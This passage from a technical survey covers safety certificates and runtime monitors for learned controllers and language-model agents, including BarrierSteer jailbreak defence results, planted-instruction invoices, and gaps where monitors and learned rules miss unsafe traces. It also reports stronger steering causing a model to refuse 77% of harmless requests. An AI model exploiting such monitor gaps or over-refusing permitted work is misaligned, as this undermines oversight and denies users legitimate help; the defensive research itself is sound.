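1. It runs the model on answers labelled safe or unsafe and records the hidden state at one layer for each token. Every state gets the label of the whole answer, so the harmless opening words of an unsafe answer also count as unsafe.
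2. It trains several small networks b₁, ..., b_K. In safe states all their values should be at least 0, and in unsafe states at least one should be negative.
3. It combines them into B(h) = −(1/κ) · ln Σ e^(−κ·bₖ(h)), where κ is a positive constant. B is never larger than the smallest bₖ, so B ≥ 0 guarantees that none of them is negative.
4. While the model writes, it treats the change u from one token's hidden state to the next as a control action. If B is too low, it replaces u with the closest change for which ∇B(h)·u + α·B(h) ≥ 0.

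The last condition resembles the one for control barrier functions, with positive values on the safe side. The main experiments use α = 0.01, so a correction only has to make up about 1% of the shortfall. A hidden state may therefore stay on the unsafe side for many tokens.

Tran and colleagues tested four models from 2023 and 2024. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before and after adding BarrierSteer:

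| Model | Nine known attacks | Adaptive attack | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The training data came from the same nine known attacks, but with different harmful requests. The adaptive attack is a better guide to what a determined attacker could do, because it appeared only in the evaluation and searches for weaknesses in the defended model. BarrierSteer blocked many of these adaptive attempts, but more than half succeeded against Gemma. Qwen's mathematics score fell by almost half.

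Stronger steering makes this trade-off worse. Raising α to 1 for Qwen reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 24.8% to 2.7%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless requests in one test, up from 29%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 55.7% to 37.8%.

The approach adds 2.4 milliseconds to each token it corrects, compared with 191 for the closest earlier method. Barriers for different topics also combine well. Tran and colleagues trained one for each of 14 kinds of harmful content. Without any barrier, Qwen gave harmful answers to 22.8% of test prompts. A single barrier reduced this to 4.7% on average, and using all 14 together reduced it to 0.9%.

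BarrierSteer gives two reasons why it offers no worst-case guarantee. The learned barriers may fail to capture the intended safety property, and the theorem concerns hidden states, not the text that the model writes. The theorem also covers only one step at a time and assumes that the hidden state moves locally as the control action specifies. After each step, the model chooses a token and computes a new hidden state from the longer text, and there is no proof that this state is on the safe side of the learned barriers.

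### A latent safety filter for robots

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, built a filter for a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Nobody has a simple formula for how the bag deforms, so the filter learns from camera images. It has four parts:

- A world model turns images into a latent state z and predicts how actions change it.
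- A margin function ℓ(z) is positive for images that people labelled safe and negative for images of a spill.
- A value function estimates how close the robot will come to a spill if it acts as safely as possible from now on.
- An action filter samples thousands of actions and picks the one closest to the policy's choice whose value is not much lower than that of the safest action.

With an exact model f of the dynamics, the value function would satisfy

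V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max over all actions a of V(f(s, a))}

The value is therefore at least 0 only if the current state is not a failure and some action leads to a state whose value is also at least 0. The states with a value of at least 0 form the largest set in which the right actions can keep the robot safe forever. The actual filter uses reinforcement learning to approximate V in the latent space.

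Two changes made this approximation useful. First, Nakamura and colleagues penalized steep changes in the margin function, because an ordinary classifier's output jumps from safe to unsafe and the value function then gives little warning before a failure. Second, they trained the value function on actions from the robot's normal policy as well as a cautious one, because the filter has to evaluate the normal policy's actions during operation.

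They ran 60 trials with each filter:

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switches to a cautious policy near danger | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| New filter without the smoothness penalty | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| New filter | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented spills, so the improvement was in completing the task. Sixty trials without a spill do not prove that spills are impossible, since a filter that fails 5% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing all sixty. Nakamura and colleagues state that the learned latent states and dynamics, and the approximations in reinforcement learning, rule out a formal guarantee.

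### From latent states back to the world

Even an exact proof in the latent space would apply to the world only under further conditions. Take the car that halves its distance from the centre of its lane at every step, where 2 metres is unsafe. Suppose that an encoder estimates this distance from a camera image as z, and that the world model also predicts that z will halve. In the world model, z ≤ 1.5 is then inductive, because the next value is at most 0.75. For the real car, the proof also needs the following:

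- Every real starting state must give z ≤ 1.5.
- The encoder must underestimate the distance by less than 0.5 metres. Otherwise a car 2 metres from the centre can satisfy z ≤ 1.5.
- The next image must give a z at most 0.75 above the prediction. Otherwise z can exceed 1.5 and the invariant fails.

These limits must hold for every image that can occur while z ≤ 1.5. A low average error is not enough, because one image with strong glare could make a car at the edge of its lane appear centred.

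The latent state may also lack information that the proof needs. If a truck hides a pedestrian, no function of the camera image can distinguish that scene from an empty road, just as no condition on the balance alone could show whether there is a reservation. Nakamura and colleagues assume that a failure is visible in the current image. Preventing the failure also requires detecting the danger beforehand, for instance from the bag's speed, which a single image may not show.

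Ravula and Ramesh measured how far a latent barrier can diverge from the physical geometry. Their planner corrects each step that the barrier rejects, and a separate simulator then checks the finished motion for collisions. With one fixed obstacle, 75.6% of plans reached the target without a collision, compared with 63.6% for the best collision classifier, but 18% of all plans still hit the obstacle, including some that missed the target. With random obstacles, 33.0% of plans succeeded and about 60% collided.

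They attribute part of this to the decoder, which can turn a step that is safe in the latent space into an unsafe motion of the arm. The training data also came from a planner that ignored obstacles. In the random setting, the planner often reached states where the barrier was already clearly negative, and in those states the condition requires very little correction.

A proof can allow for such errors if someone can bound them. Zhou and colleagues compare their learned vehicle models with the real dynamics on a grid of states, use Lipschitz constants to bound the error between grid points, and require their certificate to hold by a margin that covers this error. The grid is practical because each vehicle and its neighbours have only a few variables. A grid over camera images would have 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ points even with only two values for each of the 150,528 numbers, so the same growth with dimension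 makes it impractical to bound the encoder's error this way.

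## Guarantees from samples when the transition rule is unknown

A checker needs a transition rule, but for many agents nobody can write one down. Observations of such a system can still put an upper bound on how often it fails. With an additional assumption about the rule, they can sometimes prove an invariant.

### What 10,000 clean episodes establish

Suppose that a payment agent completes 10,000 test episodes without overdrawing the account. Let p be the probability that an episode contains an overdraft. If the episodes are independent and p is the same in each, all N episodes pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time, we solve

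(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from ln 20, which is about 3.0. For N = 10,000, the agent's violation rate is at most about 0.03% per episode, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were higher, a record with no violations would have had less than a 5% chance. At that rate, an agent that handles 100,000 invoices a year could still overdraw the account about 30 times a year.

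The calculation does not depend on how many variables the state has or how large the policy is, so it works for any agent. It assumes that the tested episodes are independent and come from the same distribution as future ones. If a deterministic agent processes the same 100 invoices 100 times each, the test contains only 100 independent episodes, and the bound rises to about 3%.

### From one step to a whole run

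Testers often sample single steps instead of whole episodes. Ten thousand independent steps without a violation give the same bound of 0.03%, now per step. For a run of 1,000 steps, the union bound adds up the probabilities:

P(some step violates) ≤ P(step 1 violates) + ... + P(step 1,000 violates) ≤ 1,000 × 0.0003 = 30%

The calculation requires the 0.03% to hold, at least on average, for the states that the run visits at steps 1 to 1,000. A sample of steps from elsewhere doesn't establish this. The steps don't need to be independent, and if they were, the figure would be only slightly lower, at 26%.

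Each reservation under the faulty payment policy changes the free money from d to d/2 − 3, so it breaks r ≤ b only if d is below 6. If a tester picks d at random between 0 and 100, 6% of reservations fail. For five reservations, the union bound would put the probability of failure at no more than 30%. But every run fails by the fifth reservation, because each reservation lowers d towards the small region where the policy is wrong.

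Testing whole runs avoids this problem. If 10,000 independent runs of 1,000 steps all finish without a safety violation, the bound on the probability of a violation in a new run is 0.03%, whatever states the runs pass through.

### The scenario approach

A bound of 3/N applies to a condition that the analyst chose before seeing the data. Suppose instead that the analyst finds the lowest balance, c, in 10,000 episodes and proposes b ≥ c. All the episodes satisfy this condition, but only because the analyst fitted c to them.

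The scenario approach accounts for the fitting. The analyst chooses m parameters by solving an optimization problem in which every sample imposes a constraint. With confidence 1 − δ, a new sample then violates the fitted condition with probability at most

ε = (2/N) · (ln(1/δ) + m)

The condition b ≥ c has one parameter, so 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence give a bound of 0.08%. With 20 parameters, the bound would be 0.46%. The formula works because at most m samples determine the solution. Removing any other sample would leave the solution unchanged, so the remaining samples serve as a test.

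The samples must be independent and come from one distribution, and the problem must have a unique solution, if necessary after tie-breaking. Each constraint must also be convex in the parameters, meaning that if two settings of the parameters satisfy it, so does any weighted average of them. A barrier that is a weighted sum of fixed polynomials, with the weights as its parameters, meets this requirement, but a neural network generally does not.

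In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) used the approach to fit barrier functions to systems whose transition rule and noise are unknown. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that the result holds with high confidence, but only for most states. They repeatedly sampled a state s from the safe set and observed one successor s′. Their function h is at least 0 inside the safe set and negative outside, and they required h(s′) ≥ γ·h(s) for a constant γ between 0 and 1. A step from a safe state that meets this condition stays in the safe set.

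N is chosen so that a random step from a random state breaks the condition with probability at most 0.25%. At most 5% of states can then have more than a 5% chance of breaking it, because otherwise the overall probability would exceed 5% × 5% = 0.25%. This guarantees, with 99.9999% confidence, that at least 95% of the states in the safe set stay there for one more step with probability at least 95%.

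Wu and colleagues tested nine systems with two to seven variables. They obtained this guarantee for five in under a second each, but no suitable h fitted the samples from the other four. In one of those four, a model of interacting species, simulated runs left the safe set. A second type of barrier, which limits an expected value, gave each state its own lower bound on the probability of staying safe.

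The number of samples rose from 15,053 for two variables to 114,253 for seven. The formula depends on the number of coefficients, which doubled with each added variable, from 4 for two variables to 128 for seven. At that rate, 20 variables would take about 840 million samples. Wu and colleagues also give a formula that covers neural networks, based on a measure of how flexible a family of functions is. Even for the smallest polynomial in their experiments, that formula would require about 127,000 samples instead of 15,053.

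If a simulator can return to the same state, observing several successors of each state strengthens the guarantee. With 1,000 states and one successor each, Wu and colleagues could guarantee a probability of 80% for 80% of the states. Ten successors per state raised the guaranteed probability to 96%.

This guarantee covers one step. Wu and colleagues suggest applying it at every step of a run, but acknowledge that this does not make every run safe. Even if every state had exactly a 95% chance of staying safe at each step, a run would have less than a 50% chance of staying safe for 14 steps. The 5% of states without a guarantee may also be the ones that every run enters, as with the payment policy.

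One of their examples also shows that sampling can miss unsafe transitions. They simulated 1,000 successors for each of a million states, and every successor stayed in the safe set, even though some disturbances push the system out of it.

*PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) treats an easier case, in which the analyst knows the transition rule but not the noise distribution. The analyst then needs only noise samples, and the guarantee can cover a fixed number of steps instead of one.

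### Extending a check to nearby states

If a function has Lipschitz constant L, moving its input by a distance ε moves its output by at most L·ε. One observed step therefore also limits where nearby states can lead.

Suppose the analyst does not know that the car halves its distance x from the centre of its lane at every step, but does know that L = 1 is a valid Lipschitz constant for the transition rule. The candidate invariant is 0 ≤ x ≤ 1.5. The analyst places the car at x = 0.75 and observes that it moves to 0.375. Every state in the candidate is at most 0.75 away from the tested one, so its successor is at most 0.375 + 1 × 0.75 = 1.125. Distances cannot be negative, so every successor stays within the candidate, and this single observation is enough to prove that the candidate is inductive.

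For a barrier B, let g(s) be the value of B after one step from s, and let L be a Lipschitz constant of g. Suppose that every state with B ≤ 0 lies within a distance ε of some sampled state sᵢ. If

g(sᵢ) + L·ε ≤ 0 for every sample

then every step from B ≤ 0 ends in B ≤ 0. This is a proof of preservation, and it holds with certainty, unlike a scenario bound. It requires steps without noise, samples throughout the candidate set, including from states that no run visits, and a correct value for L.

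The last requirement, a known Lipschitz constant L, is the weak point. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes the constant is known, on the grounds that many methods estimate one from data. But the steepest change between sampled points gives only a lower bound on L. If the policy reacts sharply to a narrow range of states between two samples, the estimate is too small and the proof is invalid. An agent that switches abruptly from one action to another may not have a Lipschitz constant.

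Choosing a very large L to be safe increases the number of samples needed. With L = 2, the single observation of the car allows a successor at 1.875 and proves nothing, so the analyst needs at least two observations. In n dimensions, halving the spacing between samples multiplies their number by about 2ⁿ. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) treats Lipschitz bounds as one of three sources of guarantees from data, alongside statistical bounds and structural knowledge of the system.

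### Assuming the form of the rule

Structural knowledge can reduce the amount of data dramatically. Suppose that the analyst knows that a reservation changes the free money according to d′ = a·d + c, with unknown a and c. Two steps from the faulty policy's trace, 100 → 47 and 47 → 20.5, give two equations:

47 = 100a + c and 20.5 = 47a + c

The solution is a = 0.5 and c = −3. This rule makes d′ negative whenever d is below 6, so the analyst finds the fault before any run has failed.

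Wooding and colleagues rely on the same idea for their k-inductive certificates. They assume that s′ = A·D(s), where D(s) is a known list of terms, such as x₁, x₂ and sin x₁, and A is an unknown matrix of coefficients. If there is no noise and the recorded steps are varied enough, A can be determined from as many steps as D(s) has terms. An SMT solver can then check a neural certificate against the fitted rule.

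Wooding and colleagues did this for three systems with two variables each. They needed only one run per system, of length 5, 6 and 7 for lists of four, five and six terms respectively. In all three cases, the solver confirmed a certificate for every state in the chosen region, which proves that the fitted system never becomes unsafe.

The proof can fail if the list of terms omits part of the real transition rule. Suppose the repaired payment policy produces the steps 100 → 50 → 25, and the analyst correctly concludes that a reservation halves the free money. If the bank also deducts a fee of 1 whenever less than 5 is free, the recorded steps don't show it. The halving rule fits the data perfectly and the proof succeeds, but the real account eventually has too little money to cover the fee. Wooding and colleagues point to related methods that allow for noise or missing terms, but these need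 a known limit on what the list leaves out.

### LUCID: a probability for several steps

*LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2025) estimates how a barrier B behaves without assuming a list of terms. It predicts the expected value of B after the next step as a weighted sum of its values at the recorded successor states. The weights depend on how similar the recorded states are to the current one. The tool builds B from sine and cosine waves. B must meet the usual barrier conditions for a random system, except that its expected value may rise by up to c in one step. If B is at most η in every starting state, the system stays safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − (η + c·T). LUCID checks the conditions on a grid, with a margin that covers the states between grid points.

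Casablanca and colleagues tested LUCID on four systems, using 1,000 recorded steps from each. The guaranteed probability of safety was 93.07% over 15 steps for a linear system with one variable, and 63.17% and 51.63% over 5 steps for two systems with two variables. For the fourth system, a car with three variables that a neural network steers past another vehicle, it was 53.66% over 5 steps and took 94 minutes to calculate. The actual probabilities, estimated by simulation from selected starting states, were about 95% to 100%.

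Because c·T grows with every step, the bound for the better of the two-variable systems would fall to zero after about 22 steps. The guarantees for both two-variable systems also apply only to the model estimated from the recorded steps. LUCID can widen its conditions to allow for estimation error, but the result covers the real system only if the allowance is large enough.

| Work | Variables | Observed data | Guarantee | Type of result |
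|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2 to 7 | 15,053 to 114,253 steps | One step, for at least 95% of states | Bounds a probability |
| Casablanca and colleagues | 1 to 3 | 1,000 steps | 5 or 15 steps, with probability 51.63% to 93.07% | Bounds a probability |
| Wooding and colleagues | 2 | One run of length 5 to 7 | All future steps | Proves an invariant, if the list of terms is complete |

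### Why a repaired candidate needs new data

Suppose a learner tries 100 candidates on the same 10,000 episodes, and each is wrong in 0.03% of episodes. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so about five will pass. Reporting one of these with "95% confidence" would be misleading, because the search was almost certain to find a candidate that passed.

If the analyst fixes all 100 candidates in advance, dividing the 5% among them solves the problem. Each candidate then has at most a 0.05% chance of passing wrongly, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.076%. This does not work for a learner that repairs its candidate after seeing where the last one failed, because the new candidate depends on the test data, so each repaired candidate needs new episodes. To keep the total risk below 5%, the analyst can allow 2.5% in the first round and halve the allowance in each later round. In the tenth round, a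 bound of 0.03% requires about 33,000 clean episodes.

Wu and colleagues correct a theorem from an earlier paper by Bai Xue, who is a coauthor of both papers, and others. The theorem's guarantee was invalid because its proof used the same samples at two levels of the argument. Wu and colleagues also question a method by other researchers that uses the full confidence allowance at each of several stages instead of dividing it among them.

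Selecting the best result can cause a similar bias. Casablanca and colleagues list ten settings of LUCID for the linear system, with guarantees from 74.87% to 93.07%, and report the highest. Picking the highest favours overly optimistic models when each bound holds only for an estimated model. It would be harmless if every bound were certain to hold for the real system.

### When the policy or its inputs change

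A sample of traces is evidence about the combination of policy and environment that produced it. The repaired payment policy would pass any number of test episodes, while the version that reserves 3 more fails by the fifth reservation. The two networks differ in a single number, but test results for one give no bound for the other. After a policy update, recorded steps can still provide information about the environment, but only for actions that the old policy took.

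The bound also depends on the inputs. Suppose 2% of real invoices contain instructions planted by an attacker, and none of the test invoices did. The tests don't rule out failure on every one of those invoices, so the overall bound rises from 0.03% to about 2.03%. If an attacker can choose every input, the original bound no longer applies, because even if only one invoice in a million causes an overdraft, the attacker can send that invoice every time.

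### Testing a certificate while the agent runs

A certificate may become invalid after deployment, so *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests it continuously against the observed steps. The certificate B must be a supermartingale, meaning that its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. The monitor collects evidence that B violates this condition, without using a model of the system.

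The monitor works like a gambler who bets that B will rise. It starts with M = 1 and multiplies M after every step by

1 + λ · (B(s′) − B(s))

The stake λ must be between 0 and 1/B(s), inclusive, and the monitor must choose it before observing s′. With λ = 4, a rise in B from 0.20 to 0.25 multiplies M by 1.2, and a fall back to 0.20 multiplies it by 0.8. If the certificate is valid, no bet is favourable on average, so M has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. In general, an alarm raised when M ≥ 1/α has a false-alarm probability of at most α.

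This limit holds however often someone checks M and whenever they stop. An ordinary 5% test does not have this property, because repeating it after every step adds another chance of a false alarm.

The stake affects only how quickly the monitor detects a bad certificate. With the simplest choice, λ = 1/B(s), the monitor raises the alarm when B reaches 20 times its starting value. Cao and colleagues instead calculate the stake from recent changes in B and set it to zero when B has been falling, which preserves the evidence collected so far.

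They ran 1,000 simulations of up to 400 steps from each of 1,000 starting states, with α = 5%. For two systems with valid certificates, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%. They then tested two invalid certificates. One became invalid when they added a disturbance at step 100, and the other, a neural network trained on samples, was invalid from the beginning.

In these tests, the monitor used a stricter threshold early in the run to avoid alarms caused by brief fluctuations. It raised an alarm in 47.27% of runs with the added disturbance and 46.69% of runs with the faulty network. More than half the runs with an invalid certificate produced no alarm, so the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a certificate is valid. Detection was also slow. With the faulty network, the evidence took about 300 steps to reach the alarm level, and a monitor that ran for only 100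 steps never raised an alarm.

An alarm indicates a problem with the certificate, not necessarily an impending accident. The system with the added disturbance never became unsafe, even in runs with alarms. With the faulty network, 42.88% of runs became unsafe, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 22.69%.

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and instructions. The three simulated tasks were opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and placing a bottle on a rack. A run was unsafe if the arm left a defined workspace. For each task, they trained a barrier on 20 normal runs, using 134 measurements from the simulator, such as joint positions and speeds. They then introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's movement commands or pushing its hand, in 180 runs in total.

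Without the monitor, 46.11% of the faulty runs became unsafe. The table shows what happened when an alarm stopped the arm, for three ways of setting the alarm threshold over the 300 steps of a run:

| Alarm threshold for M | Limit on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs | Median warning before leaving the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from about 3.7 to 10 | 27% | 10.56% | 52 steps |
| Always 10 | 10% | 22.22% | 64 steps |
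| Falls from about 546 to 10 | 10% | 36.11% | 50.5 steps |

The warning times come only from runs without the stop in which the alarm came before the arm left the workspace. In one run with the bottle, the alarm came at step 154 and the arm would have left the workspace at step 206, which is a warning of 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds at 20 steps per second. With some faults, however, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence.

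The best safety result came from the threshold with the weakest guarantee against false alarms. None of the 30 runs without a fault triggered an alarm at any setting, but by the 3/N rule, even 30 independent runs would only show that the false-alarm rate is below about 10%. The monitor and the barrier together added 0.43 milliseconds per step.

Stopping the arm does not complete its task, and only 5.56% of the faulty runs completed the task with the lowest threshold. Cao and colleagues therefore used three more runs for each fault and task to correct the movement commands. When they tested the correction from starting states they had not used to make it, the share of unsafe runs fell to 0.56% and the share of completed tasks rose to 56.11%.

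The limit on false alarms, α, applies to each run separately. With α = 5% and a valid certificate, a fleet could average up to 50 false alarms over 1,000 runs. Setting α to 0.005% for each run keeps the chance of even one false alarm across all 1,000 runs at or below 5%, but it raises the alarm threshold from 20 to 20,000 and delays detection of invalid certificates.

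## Invariants for tool-using language-model agents

Statistical bounds are a fallback for systems whose transition rule nobody can write down. A language-model agent that acts only through tools is often easier to handle, because its harness is ordinary software whose rules a checker can read.

### A proof that covers every model output

Suppose a language model now runs the payment agent, and the harness again enforces the limit on reservations. The harness carries out a "reserve" or "pay" request if the agent's rules permit it. If the model writes anything else, including a request to reserve more than b − r, the harness leaves b and r unchanged.

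The earlier proof for this agent shows that permitted reservations and payments preserve 0 ≤ r ≤ b, and a request that changes nothing preserves it trivially. The condition is therefore inductive whatever the model writes, even if it follows an instruction an attacker planted in an invoice.

The proof assumes that nothing else changes b or r, and that the harness finishes one request before it checks the next. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* gives an example of what happens otherwise. Two agents share a budget of $100,000, and one tries to spend $45,000 while the other tries to spend $60,000. Each amount is within the budget when checked alone, but together they exceed it by $5,000.

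The paper's architecture, Agentic Redux, prevents this by letting agents only propose changes. A central program, the meta-agent, has access to the whole state. It commits a change only if the change preserves every declared invariant, and it records each decision in a permanent log. The paper proves that the invariants hold no matter what the agents propose, and it applies the design to healthcare billing and the disclosure of security vulnerabilities.

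Such a proof would also hold for a model that produced random letters, so it doesn't show whether the agent is useful. It also covers only conditions that the harness can compute. The harness can check whether a payee's account number is on an approved list, but not whether the supplier delivered the goods. Agentic Redux enforces an invariant even if it is badly written, and a human supervisor can still commit a change that violates the invariant.

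### When blocking steps makes a condition true

A monitor can make a condition inductive that was not inductive before. Suppose that the harness drops the limit on reservations and instead blocks any request that would make b negative. Paying from (10, 50) used to break b ≥ 0, but the monitor now refuses that payment, so no permitted step breaks the condition. This works in general if:

- the condition holds at the start;
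- the monitor checks every step that could break the condition before the step takes effect;
- the monitor can work out in advance whether the step would break it;
- the condition still holds after a refusal.

A monitor can refuse a payment and leave the account unchanged, but a monitor for a car needs a safe action to substitute, because the car keeps moving when a steering command is refused.

Even for the payment agent, b ≥ 0 is a poor condition to enforce. The model can reserve 101 from the state (100, 0), and the monitor then has to refuse every payment. Only a payment resets r, so the agent can never pay anyone again. If the bank automatically collects reserved sums at the end of each day, the result is worse, because the monitor cannot refuse the bank's step and the balance falls to −1.

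Enforcing 0 ≤ r ≤ b avoids both problems because it blocks the excessive reservation while the agent still has safe alternatives. A monitor therefore benefits from the same strengthened invariant as a proof does, since blocking is too late once every remaining action is unsafe.

### Enforcing written rules: Agent-C and Soteria

Many rules for agents concern the order of tool calls. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which enforces such rules with an SMT solver. For example, a shop's customer service agent may look up an order only after it has identified the user by email, and only if the order belongs to that user.

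Agent-C adds each proposed call to the trace, and the solver checks whether the extended trace still satisfies the rules. If it does not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. With open-weight models, it can undo only the rejected call, while closed models have to process the whole prompt again. After a fixed number of failures, Agent-C substitutes a harmless call that records an error.

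Some rules require a later action, such as closing every file that the agent opens. Blocking individual calls cannot enforce these rules, because the agent can always close the file later. Agent-C therefore checks them when the model tries to finish, and ends the run with an error if the agent has not taken a required action.

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) adds a plan that the system checks before the agent calls any tool. The model writes the plan as a small program with branches. Dafny, a program verifier, checks that every path through the plan follows the rules and that the plan cannot get stuck. In one example, a plan cancels an airline reservation if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, but never checks whether the customer has already taken one of the flights. Dafny rejects the plan, and the model has to repair it.

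The model that carries out the plan may still deviate from it, so Soteria also has a monitor that blocks any call breaking the rules. The table compares agents with and without each system. Agent-C's results come from τ-bench, and Soteria's airline and retail results come from τ-bench's successor, τ²-bench. Toolathlon consists of long tasks, which here involve files, documents and a terminal.

| System | Model and tasks | Runs without a violation | Tasks completed without a violation |
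|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5, customer service | 77.4% → 100% | 71.8% → 75.2% |
| Agent-C | GPT-5, customer service | 83.7% → 100% | 66.1% → 70.6% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 82.0% → 100% | 52.0% → 88.0% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 87.7% → 100% | 46.5% → 90.4% |
| Soteria | Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 55.8% → 100% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

Neither system gave up task success for safety in these tests. On Toolathlon, however, Claude Opus 4.6 without a guard completed 30.2% of the tasks, counting those in which it broke the rules. Soteria reduced that total but increased the share completed within the rules.

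The perfect record is due to the monitor rather than the verified plans, since a model can deviate from a verified plan. When He and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks with verified plans but no monitor, it committed 12 violations, and only 80% of runs had none. Adding the monitor raised that share to 100%.

The 100% figure also follows from the measurement, which counted violations of the same rules that the monitor enforces. The researchers formalized each benchmark's policy as 24 to 41 formulas, which took a few hours per benchmark, and corrected some and added others while auditing the results. The experiment confirms that the monitor enforces the formulas but cannot show that they capture the whole policy.

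### Learning rules from labelled runs: AutoSpec

Rules that people write tend to be too strict in some places and too loose in others. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOSPEC*, revise them automatically, using traces that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Their tool repeats four steps:

1. It runs the current rules on all traces and collects the mistakes, which are unsafe traces that no rule flagged and safe traces that some rule did.
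2. Inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples, looks for the smallest combination of conditions that separates the missed unsafe traces from the wrongly flagged safe ones.
3. The tool uses these conditions to edit the rules, for example by adding an exception or a new rule.
4. It keeps the best edit if the edit improves the score on the labelled traces.

In the AutoSpec example, the initial rule flags every script that makes a network call. This wrongly flags nine scripts that run a package manager (a program that downloads software), so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. It then finds an unsafe script that the rule misses and adds a rule against reading credentials and contacting an external host.

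The last step, which Ma and colleagues call verification, only scores the rules on labelled data, without checking whether an agent that obeys them can still reach an unsafe state. In the example, a script that runs a package manager and also uploads a customer database would pass both rules if it reads no credentials. If no labelled trace contains such a script, the score does not reflect this failure.

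An inductiveness check can find failures that are missing from the labelled traces, as the payment agent shows. Suppose the harness has no limit and in every labelled overdraft the agent made a single reservation of more than 100. The rule "block reservations above 100" then classifies every trace correctly. A checker testing whether the rule preserves r ≤ b would find that a second reservation of 60 leads from (100, 60) to (100, 120), after which a payment overdraws the account. AutoSpec has no transition rule for finding this step, so its counterexamples are always labelled traces rather than ICE's implication pairs.

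Ma and colleagues used 291 traces: 191 from agents that execute code and 100 from simulated household robots. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged traces that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe traces that the rules flag). AutoSpec raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.98 for the code agents and from 0.49 to 0.93 for the robots.

The trace counts don't match the AutoSpec paper's description of these as results on traces held out from learning. The robot test set contains all 52 unsafe robot traces in the data. For code, AutoSpec's row implies 48 unsafe test traces, while the other methods' rows imply 38. A separate experiment, in which AutoSpec learned from 70% of the traces and was scored on the other 30%, is a better guide to performance on unseen traces. In that experiment, F1 was 0.96 for code, where the rules missed about one in twelve unsafe traces, and 0.84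 for robots, where they missed about one in nine.

One advantage of the learned rules is that people can read them. Ten practitioners compared them with explanations from a language-model classifier, and preferred the rules in 101 of 120 comparisons and rated the other 19 as ties. A reader who spots the package-manager loophole can close it before deployment.

### Learning what is normal: TraceAegis

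Labelling traces takes work, and an agent that behaves well produces few unsafe ones. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns only from normal runs. It works out the usual order of tool calls and splits each run into short sequences. A language model then summarizes the conditions under which each sequence occurs, such as a report of knee or arm pain before a referral to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar sequence, or if a language model judges that a familiar sequence does not meet its conditions.

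The researchers built two test agents, one that directs patients to hospital departments and one that submits purchase requests. They generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones for each agent. Half of the abnormal traces contain new and malicious sequences of calls. The other half follow a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as a referral to psychiatry for back pain.

With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis detected 289 of the 300 abnormal clinic traces and 280 of the 300 abnormal purchase traces. The reported precision and accuracy imply that the tests also included 300 normal traces per agent, and that TraceAegis wrongly flagged 10 normal clinic traces (3.3%) and 21 normal purchase traces (7%). The results depend heavily on the language model. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, TraceAegis wrongly flagged 108 of the 300 normal clinic traces.

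Half of the test traces were abnormal, but real attacks are much rarer, so even the better rates could be a burden in practice. If one clinic run in a thousand were abnormal, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 would raise about 34 alarms per thousand runs, and only one would be genuine.

The learned patterns are likely invariants of the agent's usual behavior. A legitimate request that needs a new sequence of tool calls triggers an alarm, and any attack in the training traces would be treated as normal.

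### Predicting violations: ProbGuard

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025), in *PROBGUARD*, estimate how likely a run is to become unsafe, so that a monitor can intervene before it does. Experts choose conditions such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of true and false is an abstract state. Like TriCEGAR, ProbGuard then fits a Markov model to recorded traces. If the traces contain nᵢ steps from state i, of which nᵢⱼ lead to state j, the estimated probability of that step is

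(nᵢⱼ + 1)/(nᵢ + kᵢ)

where kᵢ is the number of states that could follow i according to the experts. The added 1 prevents a step that nobody has observed from getting a probability of zero. During a run, ProbGuard calculates the probability of staying safe from the current state onwards and intervenes if it falls below a threshold θ.

In rarely visited states, the 1 added to each count can affect the estimate more than the data does. If a state has three possible successors and none of ten recorded steps led to the unsafe one, the estimated probability of reaching it is 1/13, or about 8%. If none of 1,000 steps led there, the estimate would be about 0.1%.

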